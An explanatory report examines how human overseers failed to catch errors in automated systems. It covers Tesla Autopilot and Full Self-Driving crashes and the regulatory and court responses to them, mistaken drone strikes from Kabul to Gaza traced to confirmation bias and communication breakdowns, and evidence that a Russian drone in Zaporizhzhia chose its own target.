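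The highway had occasional intersections, and Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot on such roads. The software still allowed automated steering there at up to 90 mph, Claims Journal's *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (2017) reports. Robert Sumwalt, the safety board's chairman, said the system had "worked as designed" but gave the driver far too much leeway to turn his attention elsewhere. The board determined that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention because he relied too much on automation.

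The board then made recommendations to Tesla, five other carmakers and NHTSA. *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, NTSB's January 2020 report on the later crash in Delray Beach, describes what happened to those recommendations.

| What the board recommended in 2017 | What had happened by January 2020 |
|---|---|
| Carmakers should limit each system to the conditions they designed it for | The other five gave acceptable responses; Tesla sent no official reply, and Autopilot still worked on any road with adequate lane markings |
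| Carmakers should find better ways to sense whether the driver is engaged | The other five described their plans; Tesla sent no official reply, but had made its hands-off alerts more frequent and added a lockout for drivers who triggered too many |
| NHTSA should develop a way to verify that carmakers set such limits | NHTSA said it had no plans to, and would act if it found a defect trend |

The Delray Beach crash happened before dawn on 1 March 2019. A 50-year-old man was driving his Model 3 to work along a highway he used every day. He set the cruise control to 69 mph, 14 mph over the limit, and switched on automated steering 2.4 seconds later. About two seconds after that, the car stopped detecting his hands on the wheel. A truck rolled past a stop sign and began to cross the highway. Neither the driver nor the car braked, and the car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof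 and killed him.

In the security video, another car passes in front of the truck about four seconds before the crash, and the truck begins to cross only after that. The Tesla was then at most about 120 metres away. It needed about 65 metres to brake to a stop, which left the driver a little under two seconds to react. The board concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action. That is probably right, especially since he needed only to slow down. The truck was moving at 11 mph, so the rest of the trailer would have cleared his path in about two seconds. But a driver who first had to look up and work out what was happening could easily have used up all the time he had to react.

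Brown fits the usual picture of complacency, in which attention fades over a long, uneventful drive, but the Delray Beach driver does not. The steering data suggest that he left the driving to Autopilot almost as soon as he switched it on, although the sensor measures turning force and may miss a hand resting lightly on the wheel. He wasn't texting or on a call, and his wife said he had been vigilant when she rode with him on Autopilot.

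Tesla's revised alerts made no difference because the driver crashed after 7.7 seconds without his hands on the wheel. At 69 mph, the first alert would have come after about 25 seconds, or roughly 770 metres of road. Automatic emergency braking didn't help either. Tesla told the board that it had not designed the system for crossing traffic, and that the radar and the camera had to agree on an object before the car would brake, which they never did.

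A limit on where Autopilot worked would have been more useful. Tesla's manual described Autopilot as designed for limited-access highways without cross traffic, but this road had 34 side roads and driveways in five miles. Switching Autopilot off there would not have stopped the truck from pulling out, but the driver would have had to steer, so he could hardly have ignored the wheel for eight seconds at 69 mph. The board named Tesla's failure to impose such a limit as a contributing factor, along with a design that let the driver disengage from driving and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to verify carmakers' safeguards.

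Tesla had explained its position during the investigation of another death. In March 2018, a Tesla SUV on Autopilot hit a crash attenuator, the cushion in front of a fixed barrier, in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. NTSB investigators identified issues including driver distraction, driver monitoring and the limits of collision avoidance systems. Tesla told them that limits on operating conditions don't apply to Level 2 systems because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them, which would make the manual's list of unsuitable roads only advice.

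### Nearly a thousand crashes

NHTSA opened its first inquiry into Autopilot after the Williston crash and closed it in January 2017, eight months before the safety board announced its findings. After crashes into emergency vehicles at the roadside, NHTSA looked for a defect trend in a new investigation, which it expanded in June 2022 and closed in April 2024.

NHTSA investigators reviewed 956 crashes, according to the agency's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). They set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise irrelevant. That left 467 crashes. In 211 of them, the car hit something in its path, and an attentive driver could have avoided the collision or made it less severe. In another 145, the car left a slippery road. In the other 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the automated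 steering.

In those 111 crashes, the driver was mistaken about which mode the car was in, a different problem from inattention alone. When a driver turned the wheel far enough, the automatic steering switched off but the cruise control stayed on. Because the car kept its speed, the driver could easily believe it was still steering. Of the 55 such crashes that investigators studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. A driver watching the road would have noticed the mistake only once the car began to drift.

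NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes, with 14 deaths, in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role. One of them, in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, was much like the Williston crash that killed Brown seven years earlier. A Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across a road with cross traffic.

The drivers in these crashes had applied enough force to the steering wheel to satisfy Tesla's monitoring and keep Autopilot on. NHTSA compared Autopilot with other carmakers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an outlier for combining weak monitoring with very permissive automation. When a driver nudged the wheel, the competing systems NHTSA tested paused their lane-centring and then resumed it. Autopilot resisted the nudge and then switched its steering off, which can discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. NHTSA also objected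 to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests a car that doesn't need its driver.

### Did the recall work?

On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall of about two million cars, effectively every model it had built with Autopilot. It stated that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update meant to make warnings more effective and reduce confusion about which functions were on. By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

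The update may not have fixed the problem. On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of the same three kinds after the update, none with recorded injuries. That count is weak evidence that the update failed. In the year to August 2023, the agency had identified 216 such crashes, or about 18 a month, so 20 in a little over four months could be an improvement. The count could also be too low, because cars received the update gradually and reports arrive late.

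NHTSA's other reasons for questioning the recall were better. Part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and a driver could easily reverse it. The agency also tested cars with and without the update and, with the camera covered, found no difference in when the driver warnings began, according to a letter to Tesla quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). The test was narrow, but it examined the warnings that the recall was supposed to improve.

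Two and a half years later, there is no public sign that NHTSA has closed the query. Even a perfect warning system might not satisfy the agency, because a driver can face forward with eyes on the road and be "a million miles away", as an expert quoted in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* put it. Cameras can detect where a driver is looking, but not whether he is thinking about the road. This makes limits on where a system operates more attractive, since they don't require knowing whether the driver is paying attention.

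### Full Self-Driving in fog

Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, also changes lanes and responds to traffic signals. It is still Level 2, and Tesla has added "(Supervised)" to the name. Because the system handles more of the trip, drivers have fewer reasons to intervene and get less practice at intervening.

NHTSA has been investigating since October 2024 how Tesla's self-driving feature copes with fog, dust and sun glare. Tesla relies on cameras alone, whereas some competitors also use lidar. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million cars, a step it must take before it can demand a recall. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that the agency was examining nine crashes in which the cameras did not detect hazards and the software failed to alert the driver quickly. Tesla told regulators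 that newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes.

In fog, the software has to detect that its sensors are obscured, and do so early enough for a human to take over. The driver can't see as far either. If he can see 100 metres ahead at 70 mph, he has about one second to react before he must brake hard, so a late alert is almost as bad as none.

NHTSA is also investigating reports that Teslas broke traffic laws while driving themselves, including by running red lights. That inquiry covered 58 incidents as of June 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026).

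### The house in Katy

A fatal crash near Houston prompted that article. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver told police he had been using the automated system. Early coverage presented the crash as a test of Tesla's technology, although the Associated Press noted that the system's role was unclear.

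However, the car's data showed that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent, according to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). The street ended at a junction where he had to turn right, but the car went straight on at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. The findings support the company on this point, since a Tesla executive had said much the same in June.

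It is still unknown why he pressed the pedal. He said he had switched on the system while changing the music and then passed out, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026). Prosecutors have charged him with manslaughter, and Avila's family is suing both him and Tesla. If he did pass out, the crash has little to do with complacency, and raises the question of whether any car, automated or not, should obey a fully pressed accelerator on a street that is about to end. The safety board has not yet determined a probable cause.

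### Who answers for misuse that everyone expects?

Tesla says that Autopilot and Full Self-Driving require a "fully attentive" driver with hands on the wheel, and that neither makes the car autonomous. This matches SAE's definition of the driver's role at Level 2.

Tesla also argues that its systems save lives. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports Tesla's figures for North America. Cars with Full Self-Driving engaged went 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions, meaning those in which an airbag deployed. Tesla estimates that the average American car goes about 699,000 miles between such collisions. The fairer comparison is with Teslas driven by hand with features such as automatic emergency braking active, which went about 2.1 million miles. That reduces the advantage from at least sevenfold to about two and a half times.

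A gap of that size would matter if it were real, but drivers choose when to use the system, and they may choose easier trips. NHTSA also found that Tesla doesn't learn of every Autopilot crash, or even every severe one, because a crash can destroy the antenna or happen where there is no signal. The figure also describes the software with a human supervising it, including every time the human prevented a crash. Even if the average is as good as Tesla believes, the car can still have a defect that kills people under crossing trailers, and a good average doesn't excuse a kind of crash that could be prevented.

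Tesla's critics reply that part of designing a product is preventing the misuse a company can predict. By 2019, Tesla had good reason to expect drivers to use Autopilot on roads with cross traffic and to stop watching, because one had died doing so. I don't think the manual's warnings answer this argument, because Tesla knew some drivers would ignore them.

 The weaker point in the critics' case is causation, since a reckless driver may crash with or without automated steering.

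On 25 April 2019, eight weeks after the Delray Beach crash, a man driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and the driver responsible for the larger share, and returned a verdict of $243 million against the company. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026).

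The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads and given it a less misleading name. The safety board had made the first point in 2017, but federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in damages suits.

Tesla has appealed, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). A manufacturers' association that supports Tesla told the court that the verdict would improperly punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The victims' side argues that Tesla misled the driver about how safe Autopilot was.

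The verdict may matter less for drivers than its size suggests. Benavides Leon was a bystander, but most people who died in Autopilot crashes were at the wheel. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that with the same division of fault, a driver suing Tesla would have collected nothing in most states, which bar claims by people who bear most of the blame. Some of these cases also never reach a jury. For example, in August 2026 Tesla agreed to settle a suit over a 2023 crash in California that killed a driver and seriously injured his passenger.

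## How did drones flown by people come to strike the wrong targets?

The Americans who killed ten civilians in a drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 had watched one car for eight hours. They saw nearly everything its driver did that day but misinterpreted it. In most of the Autopilot crashes, by contrast, the drivers had stopped watching the road.

### Kabul: eight hours behind a white Corolla

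Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, where US forces were evacuating people. In the 36 hours before the drone strike, commanders received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about further attacks, according to a briefing by General Kenneth McKenzie, who led US operations in the region as head of U.S. Central Command (2021). Some of the intelligence conflicted. A recurring detail was that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla, but this did little to narrow the search because the Corolla is considered the most common car on Afghan roads.

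The intelligence also pointed to a particular compound. As many as six Reaper drones were watching it that morning, and at 8:52 a white Corolla pulled up. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an electrical engineer at the American aid group Nutrition and Education International. The team in Qatar that would decide whether to attack, called a "strike cell", followed his car for the rest of the day.

| What the cameras showed | How the military read it |
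|---|---|
| Two men got out at the compound and received a bag (8:52 a.m.) | A link to ISIS-K; the airport bomber had also used a computer bag |
| Ahmadi loaded a package into the boot with care | Explosives, judging by its size and the "careful handling" |
| Men unloaded bags and jugs at an office compound (11:19 a.m.) | At about this time, a report came in that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies in Kabul |
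| The car made many stops on a winding route | The driver was avoiding security cameras, as ISIS-K had told its members to do |
| The car backed into a walled courtyard and a man shut the gate (4:51 p.m.) | A staging point for the attack, and an accomplice |

On what was an ordinary working day, Ahmadi picked up his employer's laptop, drove colleagues to and from work and loaded containers of water to take home to his family. New York Times reporters established this from video and from interviews with more than a dozen of his co-workers and relatives. The newspaper later sued for the military's first investigation and obtained 66 partly redacted pages. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) uses those pages to show how analysts had interpreted each act.

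The two sides still disagree about the first compound. McKenzie maintained that it was definitely associated with ISIS-K and that militants fired rockets at the airport from there the next day. The Times found that it was the home of Ahmadi's boss, and according to the military's own pages, the rockets were launched about 200 metres away. Times journalists identified the car used in that launch as a white Toyota, so the warning about a white Corolla may have been correct and the strike cell may have applied it to the wrong car. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, who reviewed the strike, similarly told Air & Space Forces Magazine and other reporters that the intelligence was probably sound but the inference linking it to "that house and that car" was not. US forces never tracked the Corolla they should have been looking for.

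At 4:51 p.m. Ahmadi reached his home, about three kilometres from the airport and closer to it than he had been all day. One person the military interviewed recalled that, because of new intelligence, the attack was by then expected the following day, but the team was afraid of losing the car. The strike cell reported two adult men, one inside the car and one beside it. At 4:53 a Reaper fired a single Hellfire missile, with its fuse set to detonate inside the car to spare people nearby. It killed Ahmadi, two other men and seven children. CIVIC (2021), a group that campaigns for civilians in war, listed the names and ages of the dead, the youngest of whom was two-year-old Hayat.

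One child was visible in the drone video two minutes before the launch, but nobody in the strike cell noticed. The inspector general told Stars and Stripes (2021) and other outlets that the child was "100% not obvious" and that a viewer would have had to be looking for one. The CIA also had a drone over the car, and according to Khan, it filmed children, possibly inside the car, moments before impact. The released pages of the military's investigation mention the CIA drone but not the children.

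### How ordinary acts became evidence

Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. People can counter it by asking how likely the evidence would be if the belief were false. For example, a man loading his car carefully might be a bomber, but he might also be carrying full water containers. If he would be equally careful in either case, his care should not change an observer's view of whether he is a bomber.

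Small misjudgements can compound quickly. Suppose analysts start out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that a car carries a bomb, or odds of 1 to 9. They watch the driver do five things and judge each to be twice as likely from a bomber as from anyone else. Each act doubles the odds, so they end at 32 to 9, or 78 percent. If innocent drivers actually do all five things as often as bombers do, the chance is still 10 percent.

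McKenzie's account fits this pattern. He said the team had built up "probabilities" as it watched, and that the "cumulative force" of the intelligence, together with the car's nearness to the airport, led to the decision. He offered the eight hours of observation as evidence of care. But watching for longer helps only if the analysts might see something that makes them less suspicious, and almost nothing Ahmadi did could have done so. His winding route looked like evasion, but if he had driven directly, he might have looked like a bomber heading for his target.

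The fireball after the strike was much larger than a Hellfire missile should produce, and officials took it as proof that the car had held explosives. Later analysis found that the most likely cause was a propane tank just behind the car, although it could not rule out a small amount of explosive.

Within 20 minutes of the strike, members of the strike team learned that analysts had seen possible civilian casualties on the video. Two to three hours after it, analysts who had gone through the footage frame by frame concluded that three children were dead, and an officer told two senior commanders in Afghanistan. Central Command's first statement that day nevertheless reported "no indications at this time" of civilian casualties. A second statement acknowledged that the later explosions might have caused some, but did not mention the three children.

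On 1 September General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called the attack a "righteous strike". The Times published its reconstruction on 10 September, and a week later McKenzie admitted that the strike had been a mistake and apologised. He pointed out, accurately, that his command had acknowledged possible civilian deaths about six hours after the strike. But it is hard to see why officials kept insisting for more than two weeks that the target was genuine.

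### What the inspector general found

General Said's team interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part in the strike. His report is classified, but a one-page summary, the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), gives three causes: execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. ("CIVCAS" means civilian casualties.) The investigation found no violation of the law of war.

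The summary doesn't list the execution errors, but it states that the assessment of who was in the target area was wrong. More is known about the communication breakdowns. The support teams operating the drones could give the strike cell additional context only through a secure chat, so an analyst with a doubt had to type a short message and hope that somebody read it in time.

He recommended that strike cells adopt procedures to counter confirmation bias and share more of what they know with the teams supporting them, and that the military review how it checks for civilians before firing. To counter confirmation bias, he proposed a "red team" to argue for other explanations of the evidence, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*. A red team might well have helped in Kabul, since it would have had to consider what else the jugs could contain.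 But the recommendations covered only hurried, defensive strikes in cities, not the planned strikes that make up much of the American drone campaign.

Steven Kwon, who runs Nutrition and Education International, called the investigation "deeply disappointing and inadequate". In the same comment, published by the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation that represented his group, he asked how the military could follow Ahmadi for eight hours without working out who he was or why he was at an American aid group's office. The car stopped at that office twice, for more than three hours in all, and a fixed address should be easier to look up than a moving car. McKenzie said only that his command "now" knew what the building was.

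Hina Shamsi of the ACLU objected that the same three failings are common in American strikes and that the recommendations would not stop them from happening again. CIVIC agreed, pointing to similar findings about US strikes in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Somalia. The inspector general answered that the strike cell's conclusion was wrong but "not unreasonable" given the information it had. Both views can be right, because people may each act reasonably within a procedure that makes it very hard for any of them to discover a mistake.

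Officials also gave conflicting accounts of how much time the cell had. McKenzie said that this was "not a rushed strike", yet in the same briefing he spoke of "extreme time pressure" and said there had been no chance to study the target's habits over a longer period. The cell had followed the car for eight hours, which is a short time to find out from the air who a stranger is. The inspector general concluded that the short timeline had made careful analysis difficult, according to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*.

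### Uruzgan: warnings that went no further

Little evidence suggests that anyone involved in the Kabul strike argued for an innocent explanation before the launch. Eleven years earlier, in the Afghan province of Uruzgan, several people did argue for one, but the commander who ordered the attack never heard their arguments.

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a US Special Forces team was in the village of Khod with Afghan troops when aircraft spotted vehicles moving a few kilometres away. The convoy eventually had three vehicles, carrying more than 30 civilians. The team's commander could not see it and relied on a Predator drone, whose crew was at an air base in Nevada. The crew followed the convoy for about three and a half hours before Kiowa helicopters attacked it with missiles and rockets. The Predator was armed but did not fire. The attack killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according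 to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

This is one of the best-documented strikes of the war because the military recorded the crew's conversations and Major General Timothy McHale questioned the people involved. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) reproduces the official transcript. The geographer Derek Gregory's essay *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, published by Geographical Imaginations, presents it alongside the testimony McHale collected.

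Image analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video as the crew and typed what they saw into a chat window. A coordinator in Nevada read the messages out, and the pilot then spoke by radio to an air controller who was with the ground commander. The commander therefore received the analysts' observations only if the crew passed them on, and in the crew's words.

At 5:34 a.m. the pilot and the camera operator thought they saw a rifle, the analysts reported a possible weapon, and the pilot told the controller immediately. Two minutes later the analysts reported a child, and soon afterwards two children. The camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the analysts were quicker to report children than rifles. He relayed the report as two "possible" children. The word "possible" does not appear in the chat messages as an intelligence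 sergeant read them to investigators, though the sergeant maintained that all such calls had been only possible. About two hours later the analysts revised their count to one adolescent, and the controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

The crew explained away other signs too. When the passengers stopped for dawn prayers, as many Afghans do, the camera operator took it as typical of the Taliban. When the passengers got out with no visible rifles, the crew supposed they had left the rifles in the vehicles.

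Shortly before 7 a.m. two American jets flew noisily over the area, and the convoy turned west, away from Khod. It could have been leaving or circling round to attack from the side (flanking). The lead analyst wrote that the vehicles were leaving and then, more urgently, that they were "too far away from blue forces to be flanking" ("blue" means friendly). The crew's coordinator dismissed this, and the pilot never relayed it. One of McHale's investigators calculated that the convoy was about 5.5 kilometres from Khod when the aircraft first tracked it and 15 kilometres away when the helicopters struck.

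In his defense, the pilot argued that assuming a threat was the cautious course because it protected the troops on the ground. This argument has some merit when the troops are about to come under fire, but much less when the supposed attackers are hours away, as one helicopter pilot judged they were. The crew could then have kept watching at little risk. One of the analysts told McHale that the crew's "desire to engage targets" had interfered with their assessments.

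The analysts also made a serious error after 7:30, when they counted 21 men of fighting age and no women in a convoy that included women. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported McHale's finding that nothing the analysts did or failed to do had "negatively influenced the engagement". That seems generous, because the helicopter crew stopped firing when it noticed brightly coloured clothes, which suggested women and children. A correct count might therefore have prevented the attack.

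Officers at the Special Forces headquarters in Kandahar nearly prevented the attack. Shortly after 8 a.m., a military lawyer there looked at the video, had someone measure the distance and advised that he saw no hostile act or intent. His commander agreed to send other helicopters to stop the vehicles and search them, if possible without shooting. The ground commander did not know about this plan. He had intercepted radio traffic about fighters gathering, believed that the Taliban were surrounding him, and cleared the Kiowas to attack. He insisted that he had reported his decision to Kandahar beforehand, but the officer on duty there said he would have stopped the attack if he had known. McHale could not settle the dispute because the reports available to him from that morning ended at 6:50.

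Further up the chain of command, a colonel at Bagram Air Field was pressing officers in Kandahar for a strike because he thought the convoy was getting closer to the troops. He admitted to investigators that he had missed an indicator in the corner of the video that showed which way the convoy was heading.

McHale called the Predator crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" and found that the crew had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was harmless. He also blamed command posts for failing to analyse the situation and then taking 12 hours to report the likely civilian deaths, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). General Stanley McChrystal, the NATO commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more.

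### Hostages nobody had counted

In January 2015, CIA drones fired on a compound in Pakistan's Shawal Valley and killed two hostages, the American aid contractor Warren Weinstein and the Italian aid worker Giovanni Lo Porto. The analysts had correctly concluded that al-Qaeda was using the compound, but they miscounted the people inside. The strike also killed Ahmed Farouq, one of the group's regional leaders, though the CIA did not know that he was there.

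The analysts had concluded from more than 400 hours of video that the compound held exactly four people. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* reports that the CIA had also used the drones' heat sensors to look for anyone hidden inside. American rules required "near certainty" that a strike would not harm civilians, and the analysts believed they had it. After the strike, the drones filmed people taking six bodies out of the rubble, according to a Washington Post article carried by the Portland Press Herald.

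Seeing no one else is good evidence that no one else is there only if the sensors would have detected them. An infrared camera measures the temperature of surfaces, so it can't detect a person in a cellar. An Italian autopsy found no blast wounds on Lo Porto, which suggested to his family's lawyer that he had suffocated. That would be consistent with his having been underground. But the lawyer did not accept this as an excuse, and told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (*Sorry for killing your son, CIA tells drone strike victim's family*, 2016) that the two men could hardly have spent 24 hours a day underground for a month. A US official told the Bureau that the surveillance had been "near-persistent" but not constant, so the cameras may also have been elsewhere when the hostages came out.

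The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* maintained that the operation was lawful and followed the government's counterterrorism policies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Deaths of 2 Western hostages won't end U.S. drone strikes* (2015), John Delaney, a congressman close to Weinstein's family, thought officials had done all they could but found it "hard to say" that they had met the standard of near certainty. The CIA did not know who any of the people in the compound were. It attacked because their behaviour and communications looked like those of al-Qaeda, and this kind of evidence does not reveal whether prisoners are also present.

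### The wrong man in Syria

On 3 May 2023 an American drone killed Lotfi Hassan Misto, a 56-year-old shepherd, as he tended his animals in Qorqanya, in north-west Syria. (Airwars, which records civilian deaths from air strikes, gives his age as 60.) Central Command announced that it had targeted a senior al-Qaeda leader, but the military had killed someone other than the person it was after.

Relatives soon told The Washington Post that Misto had no links to terrorists. According to The Hill, Central Command ordered an investigation in June that ended in November, but did not publicly admit the mistake until May 2024. *U.S. forces thought they killed a terrorist in Syria* (The Washington Post, 2024) reported that the investigation concluded US forces had confused Misto with the terrorist leader.

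Central Command has not publicly explained how it confused the two men. A letter from Senator Warren's office suggested that the Pentagon might still suffer from "deadly confirmation bias" and resist outside information. The dates give some support to the charge that it resisted outside information. The charge of confirmation bias may also be correct, but without an account of what the analysts saw and believed, nobody outside the military can tell whether the cause was that or something else, such as a wrong phone number or a mix-up of names.

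### A religious gathering and an aid convoy

Other countries' forces have made similar errors. On the night of 3 December 2023, a Nigerian army drone bombed the village of Tudun Biri, in Kaduna State, where people had gathered to celebrate the Prophet Muhammad's birthday. Nigeria's emergency agency counted 85 dead, while Amnesty International put the number at about 120. The army's spokesman said that troops on an aerial patrol had mistaken the group's activities for those of bandits, the armed gangs that raid villages in the region. Survivors said a second bomb hit people who had come to help the wounded.

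The army apologised, although a spokesman for the defence headquarters had at first stressed that terrorists hide among civilians. Nigeria has published much less about its strike than the United States did about Uruzgan. According to the army, the troops chose their target by how a crowd behaved, and a large gathering at night in an area with many bandits looked hostile to them. If the survivors are right about the second bomb, the troops also saw people running to the wounded as hostile.

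On 1 April 2024, an Israeli drone hit three cars in Gaza belonging to World Central Kitchen, an American food charity. It hit them one after another within about four minutes, killing seven aid workers. The charity had agreed its movements with the Israeli military, and its cars carried its logo on their roofs.

The Israeli military's inquiry, published four days later, found that the drone team had seen a gunman on one of the aid trucks that the cars had been escorting. The team came to believe Hamas fighters had moved into the cars, and one operator mistook a bag for a rifle. The officers running the strike had not received details of the agreed movements, and the team could not make out the logos in the dark. The inquiry concluded that the attack was a grave mistake and broke the military's own procedures. The military dismissed two officers.

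José Andrés, the charity's founder, said that Israeli forces had targeted the convoy "systematically, car by car". The charity argued that the military could not credibly investigate itself and called for an independent commission. Because one of the dead was Australian, Australia appointed Mark Binskin, a former Australian defence chief, to examine the case. He concluded that Israeli forces had not knowingly attacked the charity. He noted that armed local guards had travelled with the convoy, which may help explain why the team suspected it.

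These accounts agree that the team fired again after the first hit. Survivors had moved to another car, and the team treated the people in it as fighters trying to escape. This sequence fits both a team convinced it had found Hamas and a deliberate attack on the cars, so we can't use it to choose between the inquiry's explanation and the charity's suspicion. The gunman and the failure to pass on the convoy's plans are stronger evidence of a mistake.

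### The aircraft mostly worked

No published account of these strikes blames a broken camera or a stray missile. The Hellfire in Kabul hit the parked car it was aimed at. The Predator over Uruzgan kept three vehicles in view for hours across rough country, much of that time in the dark. The missiles in Gaza hit three separate cars. Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies drone strikes, said in The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* that such incidents are "never a weaponeering problem" and nearly always come from how people assess intelligence.

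Missiles do sometimes miss, so "never" is too strong, and cases chosen because the military attacked the wrong people will include few misses. The sensors' limits also made the errors easier to make. The crew of the drone over Gaza could not read a logo at night, and hundreds of hours of CIA camera surveillance failed to reveal two men in a building. In the Uruzgan case, the lawyer in Kandahar thought the Predator's picture was "fairly poor".

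A sharper image would have helped in some of these cases, especially with the child in the Kabul courtyard, but it would have helped Ahmadi less. The cameras showed him loading his car, but they could not show that he worked for an aid group, and no one in the strike cell found that out. The lawyer in Kandahar saw the same poor picture that the Predator crew had been watching all morning, but found no sign that the convoy was about to attack anyone.

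## What happens when software chooses or checks the target?

In Kabul and Uruzgan, people misinterpreted the video. Software now does part of the work of identifying targets. Some weapons can pick out an object to hit, as a Russian drone apparently did in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Other programs help staff decide which sites belong on a target list, and US forces relied on one before a missile strike on a school in Iran in February 2026.

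### Zaporizhzhia: a drone without a pilot

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, about 14 kilometres from the front line. It failed to clear an apartment building on the way, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap, mass-produced fixed-wing model.

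Kramer (2026) reported on the attack in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, drawing on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They believe that people programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and that its onboard software then chose what to hit there. Its developers had trained the software to recognise certain kinds of object, and it most likely chose the station's propane tanks.

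The Ukrainians began to suspect this because the drones attacking the city had no antennas for a pilot's signals but did contain a Jetson Orin. This small Nvidia computer costs a few hundred dollars and is popular with robot builders. Officials said the computer was not encrypted, so they could look at the stored images and code.

| Finding | Who supports it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No control antennas | Ukrainian investigators | An autopilot could have followed a preset route |
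| No radio signals from a group of about six drones | The regional governor, the city's air defence commander and a crew on duty that day | The same |
| An Nvidia computer on board | Ukrainian investigators; Nvidia identified the model from photographs of two other drones | The drone may have needed it only to navigate |
| Stored images of the terrain | Ukrainian officials | They explain how it found its way, not how it chose a target |
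| Code listing types of object to attack | Ukrainian officials | Whether the software used it on this flight, and what it locked on to |

A longer version of the Times report, published in Romanian by Antena 3 as *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, concedes that missing antennas prove little, because autopilots have flown preset routes for decades. It argues that a drone that only flew a preset route would not need an Nvidia chip. But navigation could also explain the chip, because the computer held terrain images for the drone to compare with its camera's view to stay on course, and that comparison takes computing power. The code is therefore the best evidence that the drone could choose its own target, and only Ukrainian officials have described the code.

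Ukrainian officials showed reporters two unexploded drones, and Nvidia confirmed what the computers in the photographs were. Those drones came from earlier attacks, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the Times article.

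Ukraine's account is plausible because it fits what Ukrainian specialists had already found in another Russian drone, although Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* bases the case that the V2U chooses its own targets on the same combination of missing communication parts and a capable computer, and on how the drones behaved in the air.

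Even if the code is exactly as officials describe it, it shows only what the drone was able to do. To establish what the drone did in its last few seconds, an investigator would need a log of what the camera recorded, which objects the software detected and which one it steered towards. Nobody has published such a log. The drone's behaviour doesn't show which object, if any, it chose, because it crashed before reaching one.

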